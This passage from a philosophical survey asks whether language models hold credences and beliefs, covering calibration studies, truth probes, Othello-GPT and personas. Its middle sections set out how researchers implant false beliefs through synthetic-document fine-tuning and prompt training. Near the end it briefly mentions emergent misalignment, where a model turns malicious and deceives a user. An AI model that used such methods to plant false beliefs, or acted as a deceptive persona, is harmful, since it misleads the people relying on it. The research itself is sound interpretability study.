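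All sixteen combinations of model and condition failed this test, though often by a small margin. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict who was ill if they knew the decision as well as the stated probability. Knowing the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

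They also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the sixteen combinations. In six, the result was compatible with no more than a weak tendency, and in one (Llama on feverish children), the decisions clearly moved the wrong way at some point.

A model could pass both tests and still break the rules of probability. If half of all patients like this one smoke, and the model gives a 30 per cent chance of disease to those who smoke and 20 per cent to those who do not, it should give 25 per cent when it does not know whether the patient smokes. All the models did worse on this test than an ordinary statistical program, and doing well on the other tests did not guarantee doing well on this one. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that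 models depart from the rules of probability in some of the same systematic ways as people. Smolin and Wilder also cite *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), by Chacha Chen and colleagues, on inconsistencies within models' probabilistic beliefs.

### Different models and different tests

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three main studies have no models in common. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, while the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study belong to the GPT-5.6 family. The weaker models in that study were much less coherent than the strongest ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports earlier findings that larger models break the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

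The tests also demand different things. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best possible bet. Smolin and Wilder's main test asks only whether decisions are predictable from a common number, and since it estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the model's behaviour, a model can misjudge every bet in the same way and still do well. None of this requires its credences to obey Bayes' theorem. The 5 per cent that Yamin and colleagues found missing from the stated probabilities of the better models is quite compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one stated probability does most of the work of sixteen answers. (Wilder was an author of both papers.)

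The coherence of a model's answers also depends on whether the questions come up in the same conversation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), probabilities from separate conversations often failed to add up to one, or differed for the same event under different descriptions. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. Models that answered without reasoning first did badly at Bayesian updating, and Pal and colleagues' diabetes test required a single-character answer.

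In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often had useful estimates of their own uncertainty but kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer made it better to abstain. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models, by contrast, acted according to the costs they were given. Applying a rule about screening patients may be easier than withholding an answer after training that rewards answering. Finding out whether the newest models would still bet against their own forecasts would require running Pal and colleagues' market test on them.

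### Three ways to measure confidence

All these studies rely on some way of measuring how confident a model is. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that even if models have credences, none of the usual ways of measuring them is clearly reliable.

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in a claim is to ask it. Keeling and Street object that the reply is a random draw, so even a model that has a credence will report it correctly only by luck. This is a good reason not to trust a single reply, but it does not apply to the average of a hundred. A person who is fairly sure of something might also say "80 per cent" today and "85" tomorrow.

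Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If "It is raining" comes up in 95 runs out of 100, the model's credence is supposedly about 0.95. But the count depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature and top-p. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. The model without weather data gave "raining" a probability of 50 per cent, so with a threshold of 40 per cent, "raining" is the only token left and the model outputs it every time. Its credence would then supposedly be 1, but it would be odd if changing a setting made the model certain of the weather.

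Keeling and Street allow that a temperature of 1 (which Smolin and Wilder also used) with no tokens discarded is less arbitrary than other settings, since it leaves the probabilities as training left them. They still see no positive reason why the proportions should match the model's credence.

The last method is to look at the probabilities of the tokens directly. Suppose that after the question "Is it raining in Leeds?" the model gives these probabilities, which are invented:

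| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50% |
| "Sure" | 10% |
| "No" | 20% |
| "Probably" | 12% |
| Anything else | 8% |

We might take the model's credence to be the probability of "Yes", which is 50 per cent. But "Sure" is also a way of saying yes, and adding it gives 60. Then again, some of the remaining probability belongs to words that do not answer the question at all. If we leave those out and divide the yes-answers by the yes-answers and no-answers together, we get

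$$\frac{0.50+0.10}{0.50+0.10+0.20}=0.75$$

This ignores "Probably", which does express an opinion about the rain. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent probability of saying "Probably" with a 50 per cent probability of saying "Yes". The figures may also change if the question is reworded as "Is it true that it is raining in Leeds?", even though the meaning is the same.

These difficulties arise because a token's probability concerns which word comes next, whereas a credence concerns whether something is true. If someone asks a model for the opening line of a gloomy story set in Leeds, the model may give "raining" a probability of 90 per cent without being 90 per cent confident of anything about Leeds.

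Smolin and Wilder's method avoids some of these objections because it treats each answer as an imperfect sign of the credence and doesn't need a formula to convert a single answer into a credence. But Keeling and Street point out that many economists use "credence" to mean just a number that represents an agent's pattern of choices, while most philosophers mean a real state of mind that helps cause those choices. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean the state of mind. Smolin and Wilder have good evidence that at least the strongest models have credences in the economists' sense, but leave open whether models have them in the philosophers' sense.

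### What good prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They studied single decisions about questions with two possible answers, a small part of what people use models for. They also warn that models may form and revise beliefs differently from people.

This evidence should carry the most weight with interpretationists, provided that no simpler description explains the answers equally well. A hospital spreadsheet that adds up points for age, diabetes and blood pressure could give sixteen coherent answers about kidney disease, and we would explain them by its formula. A language model is harder to explain this way, because the same weights also produce coherent answers about werewolves and survey experiments, and nobody wrote a formula for any of them. The evidence on desires is weaker. The prompts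 usually supplied the aim, so the results mostly show how well a model adopts other people's aims.

For a dispositionalist, the sixteen answers are a sample of the dispositions that make up a belief. The sample is fairly uniform, because every answer is a reply to a question about the case at hand. A doctor who believes that a patient has kidney disease will also mention it when someone asks about painkillers, but an agent that manages medical records might not. If belief also requires feelings like surprise, or at least the possibility of consciousness, predicting a model's choices cannot show that the model meets that condition.

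Representationalists want to know what is inside the model, but $z$ is a number in Smolin and Wilder's equations. One model might work out how likely the disease is and use the result to answer whatever question comes next. Another might compute each of the sixteen answers separately from the patient's age and blood pressure, and training might have made the answers consistent. Like Block's machine and an intelligent speaker, the two models could behave identically, but only the first would have a single state that played the role of a belief. Even that state might represent how likely a doctor would be to diagnose the disease, rather than how likely the patient is to have it. We could try to distinguish these two possibilities by choosing cases that doctors usually get wrong. We would have to look at the activations to find out whether there is a shared state at all.

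## Evidence from a model's internal states

Suppose a researcher examines the activations of a model that gives coherent answers about kidney patients. In a middle layer, she finds a pattern that is strong for patients who probably have the disease and weak for the others. This pattern may be the credence that explains the answers, or it may be a side effect that plays no part in producing them. Similarly, a laptop gets warmer as its processor works harder, but the warmth doesn't contribute to the computation.

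Two of the conditions on representation that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss help to tell these possibilities apart. The state must carry information about the disease, meaning that it varies reliably with the disease, and the system must use the state in a way that makes sense if the state is about the disease. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, many theories of mental content rely on one or both of these ideas. Theories based on information work well for perception, since some nerve cells fire when an edge at a certain angle is in front of the eye, while theories based on use work better for abstract concepts such as addition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a third requirement, taken from the philosopher Harding, that the state must be able to misrepresent, so there must be some standard by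 which it can be wrong.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. You may place a disc only where it traps a line of your opponent's discs between itself and another of yours, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on games written as lists of squares, such as "d3, c5". The lists did not mention colours and the network had no access to a board, but it still learned to predict good next moves. It could have done this by learning which squares tend to follow which, or by keeping track of the discs.

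Li and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that take a network's activations as input. A probe could predict from the activations alone whether there was a black disc on e4, so the activations carried information about the board. But the first probes were fairly complicated, and a sufficiently complicated probe might have computed the position itself from traces of the moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later got good results with simpler probes that classified discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. So if the network represents anything, it may represent that the player to move has a disc on e4, and not that there is a black disc there.

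Researchers can test whether a network uses a pattern in its activations to choose moves by editing that pattern. Suppose a game of Othello begins with black playing d3. Black now has discs on d3, d4, d5 and e4, white has one on e5, and white's legal moves are c3, c5 and e3. A researcher then edits the activations so that they correspond to a white disc on e4. If white had a disc there, e3 would be illegal because it would no longer trap any black discs, but c2, c4 and c6 would become legal. A network that used this pattern to choose moves should therefore give less probability to e3 and more to c2, c4 and c6. After Li and colleagues made edits of this kind, the network's moves fit the edited board better than the real one.

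After such an edit the network's state is wrong, because the moves so far put a black disc on e4. But if a state simply represented whatever caused it, the edited state would correctly represent the researcher's interference. Training gives us a reason to say that the state is supposed to match the board. It adjusted the network to predict moves in actual games, and the state helps with that only when it matches the position the moves have produced.

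Othello-GPT therefore seems to pass all three tests. It is less clear whether it has beliefs about the board, because it can use the information only to predict the next move.

### Training a truth probe

A researcher who wanted to know everything a chatbot represents could not train a separate probe for every fact. It would be easier if the model marked sentences as true or false in the same way regardless of topic. A truth probe is an attempt to read such a mark.

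The researcher first collects statements whose truth is not in doubt, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". She runs each one through the model and records the activations $h$ at one layer, often at the last token. The probe then computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The probe takes only the activations as input, not the sentences. We can think of $w$ as a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements, preferably about new subjects.

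Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with similar probes in 2023, but their statements included "Penguins can fly" and no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier study in which they added negated statements. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not help much.

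Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why this happens. They argue that models have two directions related to truth. One, which we can call $g$, works for all statements, and the other, $q$, reverses when a statement is negated. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form,

$$h\approx\mu+\tau g+\tau s\,q$$

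where $\mu$ is an average that doesn't depend on truth. True and false affirmative statements differ along $g+q$, so a probe trained only on these learns roughly $w=g+q$. When it meets a negated statement, the part of its score that depends on truth is

$$\tau\,(g+q)\cdot(g-q)=\tau\,(|g|^2-|q|^2)$$

If $g$ and $q$ are about equally strong, this is close to zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $q$ is stronger, the probe tends to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to separate $g$ from $q$.

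### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022, before any of this, Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find a model's knowledge without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question they made two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". They adjusted the activations for the two groups so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

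$$L=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises it for favouring neither answer. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of $0.01+0.04=0.05$, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

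But the formula doesn't refer to truth, so a probe could score well by detecting some other property. For example, it could detect what most Westerners believe, since they generally don't believe both a statement and its negation. Also, if a probe's probabilities always add up to one, reversing all its answers leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers need another way to determine which end means "true". Herrmann and Levinstein found that the method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. It is now mainly of historical interest, and the experiments described below used labelled examples.

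### Four standards for a belief-like state

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein asked when it would be useful to call a state a belief. They proposed four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

- *Accuracy.* On questions where the model should know the answer, the state should usually be right. Azaria and Mitchell's probes seemed to have found such a state until the test included negations.
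- *Coherence.* The readings should fit together. If the state marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup". Burns and colleagues' probes did not manage this with rephrased negations.
- *Uniformity.* One way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and everything else. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction of truth could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Bürger and colleagues' direction $g$ does better, since it also works on new topics.
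- *Use.* The state should influence the output as a belief would. Marks and Tegmark asked a model to label statements as true or false and shifted its activations along the direction they had found. This could change how the model treated a statement.

Labelling statements is a narrow task, though. Someone's belief about umbrellas should also affect the advice she gives about them. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If that state plays the role of a belief, the model might now recommend the newspaper. This is only an illustration, but testing whether the shift changes the model's advice is better than testing only how the model labels statements.

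Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition, and it seems to matter because it makes beliefs easier to measure. A model might have beliefs about both cities and numbers even if it tracked truth differently for each.

Accuracy is harder to justify as a requirement, because false beliefs are still beliefs. Someone who grew up with bad textbooks may have many of them. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, but thought this would be too hard to test. They also argue that we attribute beliefs to models partly to explain their success, and true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones. Like Davidson's interpreter, they start with obvious matters, on which a believer is likely to be right. They don't require accuracy on every subject, and they allow that accuracy may be the wrong standard for a model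 trained on specially chosen falsehoods.

This is a good reason to use accuracy to find beliefs, but it does not make accuracy part of what a belief is. We can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water because we already know those temperatures, and then use it where we don't. Similarly, we can train a truth probe on settled questions and then apply it where the model may be mistaken. A probe that always matched the facts, even when the model was mistaken, would not be measuring the model's beliefs. So we need cases in which the model is mistaken, and researchers can now produce them deliberately.

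### Baking cakes at 450°F

One way to give a model a false belief is to find the activations that matter most for a fact and edit the part of the network that produces them. In a well-known example that Chalmers discusses, an edit made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. If it believed the tower was there, we would also expect it to continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but it did not.

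Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this sort of editing with two other methods, using Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts. Some facts were plausible events dated before or after the end of the model's training data. Others were subtle technical errors or absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One method was to assert the fact in a persuasive prompt. In the other, synthetic document fine-tuning, they had another model write 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles and textbook passages, and then trained Llama on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

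One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model would use it, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these tasks is a direct question about cakes, but a baker who believed the false fact would respond to them differently. Prompted and fine-tuned models used most of the false facts in such tasks, although they did worse on the absurd ones. Edited models mostly failed to use the false facts. A belief in the inverse cube law also affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

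When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of one description of a false fact, it gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as a model trained on varied documents, but it applied the fact much less to other problems. For the more plausible facts, 10,000 documents were enough to make the model often give the false answer to direct questions. Absurd facts needed more variety. In one case, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones, for the same amount of training, lowered the rate of false answers to open questions from 80 per cent to 50.

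*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers to political questions, though less so on questions further from the training topics. The training still affected their results on a separate test for gender bias.

### Whether the false belief survives

Slocum and colleagues then told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another test, a second language model argued against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave the fact up, while the fine-tuned ones usually kept it and sometimes argued that the other model should accept it. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference, even at 1,200 tokens. In one passage, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still concluded that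 450°F was right.

The fine-tuned models were not always consistent. The one trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as the error. Someone who had really come to believe the law would have defended the text.

They also trained truth probes on the model's internal states, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probes classified the implanted statement as true and the correct one as false. This is strong evidence that such probes measure something about the model, not just whether a statement is true. However, the probes gave similar results for the prompted models, which soon conceded when challenged. So when a probe classifies a claim as true, the model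 may only be going along with it for now.

In a stricter test, however, probes could still detect most implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. When they implanted facts by fine-tuning, the probes missed only the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before.

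A probe's ability to distinguish an implanted fact from real knowledge does not show that the model disbelieves the implanted fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have responded to that difference. One probe also responded to features connected with hypothetical situations. This is more worrying, because the model may have been partly treating the implanted fact as a supposition.

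### One model for ten thousand falsehoods

Fine-tuning a new model for every false fact is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever appeared in a "facts" field in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact placed in that field, and tested it on facts not used in training. An answer counted as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 per cent of the time, partly because its answers tended to mention the fact's source. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

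The test facts came from the same source as the training facts, and results were lower on two public collections. The model also gave in more easily under pressure than one fine-tuned on a single fact. When Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, it mentioned the prompt less often. But they warn that this reward makes the model's behaviour less trustworthy evidence of belief, since it comes close to training the model to pass the test.

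They therefore also used a "Jacobian lens", which translates a middle layer's activations into words by estimating how they would affect the final output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model processed an answer based on the false fact. These words came up often in the original model, but in the trained model they were about as rare as when it processed true facts.

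This is some evidence that the trained model was not silently rejecting the claim. But the absence of these words does not distinguish believing the claim from supposing it. A novelist who writes that it is snowing in Leeds in July does not have to think "false" at every sentence.

These experiments show that training can change what a model says about a fact, how it uses the fact and how it represents the fact internally, often together. The experiments used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so how far the results apply to the largest commercial systems is uncertain, though Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked better on larger models.

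### Chalmers's log of thoughts

A truth probe can only be used on statements that someone has thought of testing. Chalmers would like to have a running record of all the important attitudes in a system, which he calls a thought log. For an agent that is arranging an outdoor wedding, part of the log might read:

- Goal: the guests stay dry.
- Judgment (credence 0.8): it will rain on Saturday.
- Judgment (credence 0.95): the village hall is free.
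- Goal: book the village hall.

Ideally, the log would also show which entries led to which. Chalmers calls the project propositional interpretability and expects it to take a long time. A complete log would be impossible, because a system that believes it will rain arguably also believes that either it will rain or the moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many other statements of that form. He suggests recording mainly the judgments active at a given moment, which are in the activations, and leaving out most of what is stored in the weights.

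Researchers can already keep a simpler record, a log of which concepts are active as a model works. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations using a few features from a very long list. Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying that feature made the model bring up the bridge repeatedly.

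But knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify a proposition. If a text states that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Norway, the concepts of Greg, Maria, Italy, Norway and living somewhere would all be active. The same concepts would be active if the text stated that Greg lives in Norway and Maria in Italy. Russell had the same difficulty distinguishing the belief that Desdemona loves Cassio from the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 by training probes to detect names and countries, and another to detect which name the model had bound to which country. By combining the probes' outputs, they could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. So far this method works only for a few kinds of sentence in simple, artificial settings.

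Finding a proposition in a model's internal states doesn't show that the model has an attitude toward it, since the text about Greg may be only a story. Researchers can train truth probes because they know which statements are true, but they have no similar list of a model's goals for training a goal probe. A chain of thought is written in sentences and sometimes states a goal, but it is an unreliable guide to how the model reached its answer and can leave out attitudes that mattered.

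### Believing and merely accepting

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede think that researchers have been too quick to look inside models. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a May 2026 draft, they argue that we can't tell which attitude an internal state is without studying what the system does in many different situations.

Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from Michael Bratman. A human wedding planner might think the chance of rain is only 30 per cent but still plan on the assumption that it will rain, booking a hall and ordering umbrellas, because a soaked wedding would be a disaster. She accepts that it will rain without believing it, and she would turn down an even bet on rain. What she accepts depends on the stakes, though her beliefs should depend only on the evidence.

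A state of acceptance would guide the planner's actions, fit with her other plans and affect many subjects, so it could pass most of the tests for belief. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine enough to distinguish acceptance from belief. Slocum and colleagues' results lend this doubt some support, because their ordinary truth probes gave similar readings for prompted and fine-tuned models, and the difference appeared only in response to an argument.

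Friedman and Duede also draw on research into electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists had studied the fish with signals applied to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produces much narrower signals, and this led them to discover a mechanism for filtering such signals. Similarly, Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary a model's prompts, tools and earlier conversation before they interpret its parts. In one study they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. Without looking at any activations, the researchers found that the models' stated opinions and choices both shifted after the models had read or debated more about the subject.

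However, behaviour alone also leaves different explanations open. Sutradhar and Roger point out that people can train a model to say it believes something, so such a statement does not prove that the model believes it. A better reply to Friedman and Duede is that researchers can study internal states and behaviour together. Millière and Buckner stress that decoding information from a model gives only correlational evidence, and that researchers have to change the model's internal state to show that it uses the information. Such an intervention is itself a behavioural experiment, with the advantage that researchers can change one state and keep the prompt the same, whereas a new prompt changes many things in the model at once.

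This suggests a way to test for acceptance. Researchers could give a model the same weather forecast in several prompts, some about an outdoor wedding and others where little depends on the weather. If a probe for the chance of rain stayed near 30 per cent while the model's plans became more cautious, the probed state would be behaving like a credence. If the probe's reading rose with the stakes, the state would look more like acceptance. The researchers could then edit the state in each prompt and check whether the model's plans and bets changed as they should. Friedman and Duede rightly say that designing suitable data for such a probe would be a research task in itself, but it does not seem impossible.

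Even on this reply, a probe's reading means little until we know what the model does with the state. Friedman and Duede also claim that most of the research should be on behaviour. Whether they are right depends on what we want to know. To decide whether a model gives safe advice about kidney disease, we may only need to test its advice in a wide enough range of situations. A representationalist, who wants to know whether a single state underlies the advice, also has to examine the model's internal states.

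## Whether a model's statement expresses a belief of its own

Suppose the model with the weather report believes that it is raining in Leeds. It advises the user to take an umbrella, and a truth probe gives a high reading. When researchers edit the state behind that reading, the advice changes to sunglasses. Even so, when the model says "It is raining", the sentence may not express that belief. An actor who has just come in from the rain can say "It is raining" because it is his next line, and he would have said it on a dry day too.

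### The weather report and Searle's conditions

The model easily meets several of Searle's conditions for making a statement. The report is better evidence than most people have, and the user asked because she doesn't already know the answer. Sincerity also requires the model to believe what it states, and we have assumed that it does.

The intention in action is harder to establish, because something in the model would have to bring about the words and also make them true or false depending on whether it is raining. There is some evidence for the first part. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Claude produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model began the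 new line, and it pushed the following words towards that ending.

But this was a plan to produce a word, and a poet can choose a rhyme without claiming that anyone was hungry, just as the woman in Leeds can test a microphone with a sentence she doesn't mean. We would want some sign that the model corrects its sentence when it doesn't match the facts, as the detective in the supermarket corrects his list. If a newer report arrived and the model output "Sorry, it has stopped now," that would be some evidence that its statement has the direction of fit of a belief. Post-training may have taught the model to make such corrections, but that doesn't by itself discount the evidence, since parents also teach children to correct their mistakes.

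Searle's conditions require the speaker to have the belief, but they do not require the belief to lead her to speak. This seldom matters with people. A model, however, might copy the word "rain" from the report into its answer and separately form the belief that guides its advice. It would then be sincere only by coincidence. Researchers could check by editing the belief and leaving the report unchanged. If the advice changed but the model still output "It is raining", the sentence would not have come from the belief. It also would not express the belief in Mitchell Green's stricter sense, which requires behaviour to show a belief in order to express it.

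### Who makes the statement

Cappelen and Dever, who hold that ChatGPT really answers questions, would presumably say that the model itself asserts that it is raining. Robert Brandom's commitment account could also support this conclusion, without attributing beliefs to the model. If the user asks how the model knows, it can cite the report, and it will usually withdraw the claim if she points out that the report is for Leeds, Alabama.

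However, it is not clear that anyone can hold the model responsible. If the woman in Leeds keeps getting the weather wrong, her flatmate will stop believing her, and that may bother her. A chatbot cannot take back on Wednesday what it said on Monday if it has no record of the conversation. Users may abandon an unreliable chatbot, but the company that sells it bears the loss.

Perhaps, then, the company makes the statement through the model, as a builder speaks through a press officer. If an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that he can claim a refund, he will reasonably expect the airline to pay, whatever the chatbot believes. In other cases the user is the speaker, as when she asks a model to write a letter of complaint and then signs it. But neither the company nor the user seems to have stated that it is raining in Leeds. Nobody at the company had considered the matter, and the user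 asked because she didn't know. A company that pays for its chatbot's mistakes may, like the roofer with his guarantee, only be covering the cost of errors without vouching for each statement.

On Mallory's fictionalism, a chatbot tells us things only within a game of make-believe. We can still learn from its output, and he connects this with how we learn from scientific instruments. A thermometer asserts nothing, but we find out the temperature by reading it. The comparison is limited, since we can ask a chatbot for its reasons but not a thermometer. Another objection is that many users do not seem to be pretending. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026) cites a survey of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be conscious.

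The conversation is still real, because the user asks a question and gets a reply that she can challenge. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) distinguishes the reality of a conversation from beliefs about who or what is taking part. Someone who plays chess against a computer can really lose, but the computer's victory doesn't show that it wanted to win. A press officer may privately believe that a bridge is safe even though her announcement expresses no opinion of her own. So we can't tell whether the model's words express its belief just by deciding who made the statement.

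### Weights, conversations and personas

If a belief did produce the words, we can also ask what held it, since "the model" can mean several things. The weights are a poor candidate because they stay the same across conversations. One conversation may include a report that it is raining in Leeds, and another, an hour later, a report that the rain has stopped. The weights would have to believe both reports, though neither changes them. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process successive messages from one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and each machine may handle other conversations at the same time.

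Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation threads, and that these entities have at least quasi-beliefs. An alternative is that we talk to an instance, one model running in one conversation. If software switches models partway through a conversation, perhaps to give a hard question to a model that reasons for longer, Chalmers counts one interlocutor throughout, while Beckmann and Butlin would count two.

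Their argument depends on how models carry information forward. For each token, a model stores lists of numbers that it can use when processing later tokens. A different model can't use them, so it must process the whole transcript again to compute its own. If a different model took over just after "His hunger", the plan to end with "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit". A belief about the rain would be more likely to survive, because the new model would read the same weather report. The choice between the thread and the instance therefore matters most for states that have not yet appeared in the text.

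Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single instance is a lasting believer, because he thinks little except the transcript connects one step of the computation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in the open model Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. But a large amount of information doesn't by itself make a believer. The rabbit example seems to be the better reply, because in it a state that worked like an intention lasted across several words.

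An instance can also change character. Post-training usually gives a model the persona of a helpful assistant, but users can sometimes move it away from this. Chalmers has received many emails from people who think a conscious being has emerged in their conversations, and he calls this character "Aura". Lu and colleagues pushed a model towards such a character by repeatedly asking it about its own experience, and tracked the change in its activations. When they limited how far the activations could move from the assistant's, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

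Beckmann and Butlin therefore seriously consider two other candidates for the believer. One is the part of an instance during which a single persona is active, so that the assistant and Aura would be different minds in the same conversation. The other is the machinery in the model that produces the persona, wherever it is active. On the second view, two users who talk to Aura are talking to the same mind, and if they give it conflicting news, it will believe both a proposition and its negation. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who has different beliefs at different times. But the two conversations may happen at the same time, and neither belief tends to correct the other.

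The main objection to dividing an instance by persona is that the new persona inherits the old one's memories. If the assistant reads the weather report and the conversation later drifts towards the Aura persona, Aura can still use the report. It seems simpler to say that one believer has changed character. Similarly, we normally think that Phineas Gage, a railway worker, remained the same person even though he became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his skull.

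Beckmann and Butlin's own experiments raise another difficulty. In a small test on the open model Qwen 3 32B, the assistant persona seemed to be active only while the model was writing, not while it was reading the user's words. If this also holds for text returned by a tool, the persona would be inactive when the weather report arrived. One could say that the persona persists because the model is ready to return to it, much as a person keeps her beliefs while asleep.

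The instance looks like the best candidate for the believer when the belief is about this afternoon's weather. Smolin and Wilder's branching test also supports treating instances separately, since a model's credence shifted with the reasoning in a particular conversation. But one finding favours personas. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction in the activations that marks claims as true or false also depends on the persona. If that holds generally, we may have to identify the active persona before we can say what an instance believes.

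### Rain outside and sunshine in the story

Suppose the model outputs "It is raining", and the user then asks for a short scene set in Leeds that same afternoon. In the scene, Inspector Hobbs looks at a blue sky and tells her sergeant, "It's perfectly dry." The user then asks whether she herself needs an umbrella, and the model recommends one.

If the instance is the believer, it need not have contradicted itself. A novelist who knows that it is raining can write the inspector's line without lying or changing her mind. The line is expressive of belief in Green's sense, but the belief belongs to a character who doesn't exist. Beckmann and Butlin would probably agree, because they distinguish a role from a persona. They cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin mostly kept their internal representations of what was true. Those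 representations changed more widely in "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. A malicious persona that told the user it was dry so that she would get soaked would be a better case for a second mind than Inspector Hobbs.

Some people think that the assistant is a character too. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing roles, so that we can talk about their beliefs without meaning it literally. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) proposes that a model starts out uncommitted to any particular set of beliefs, and that the text in its context narrows down what a hypothetical author of that text would believe and want. On this view, the assistant's line is what a helpful assistant would say, the inspector's is what an inspector in that story would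 say, and neither has to express a belief of the model's own.

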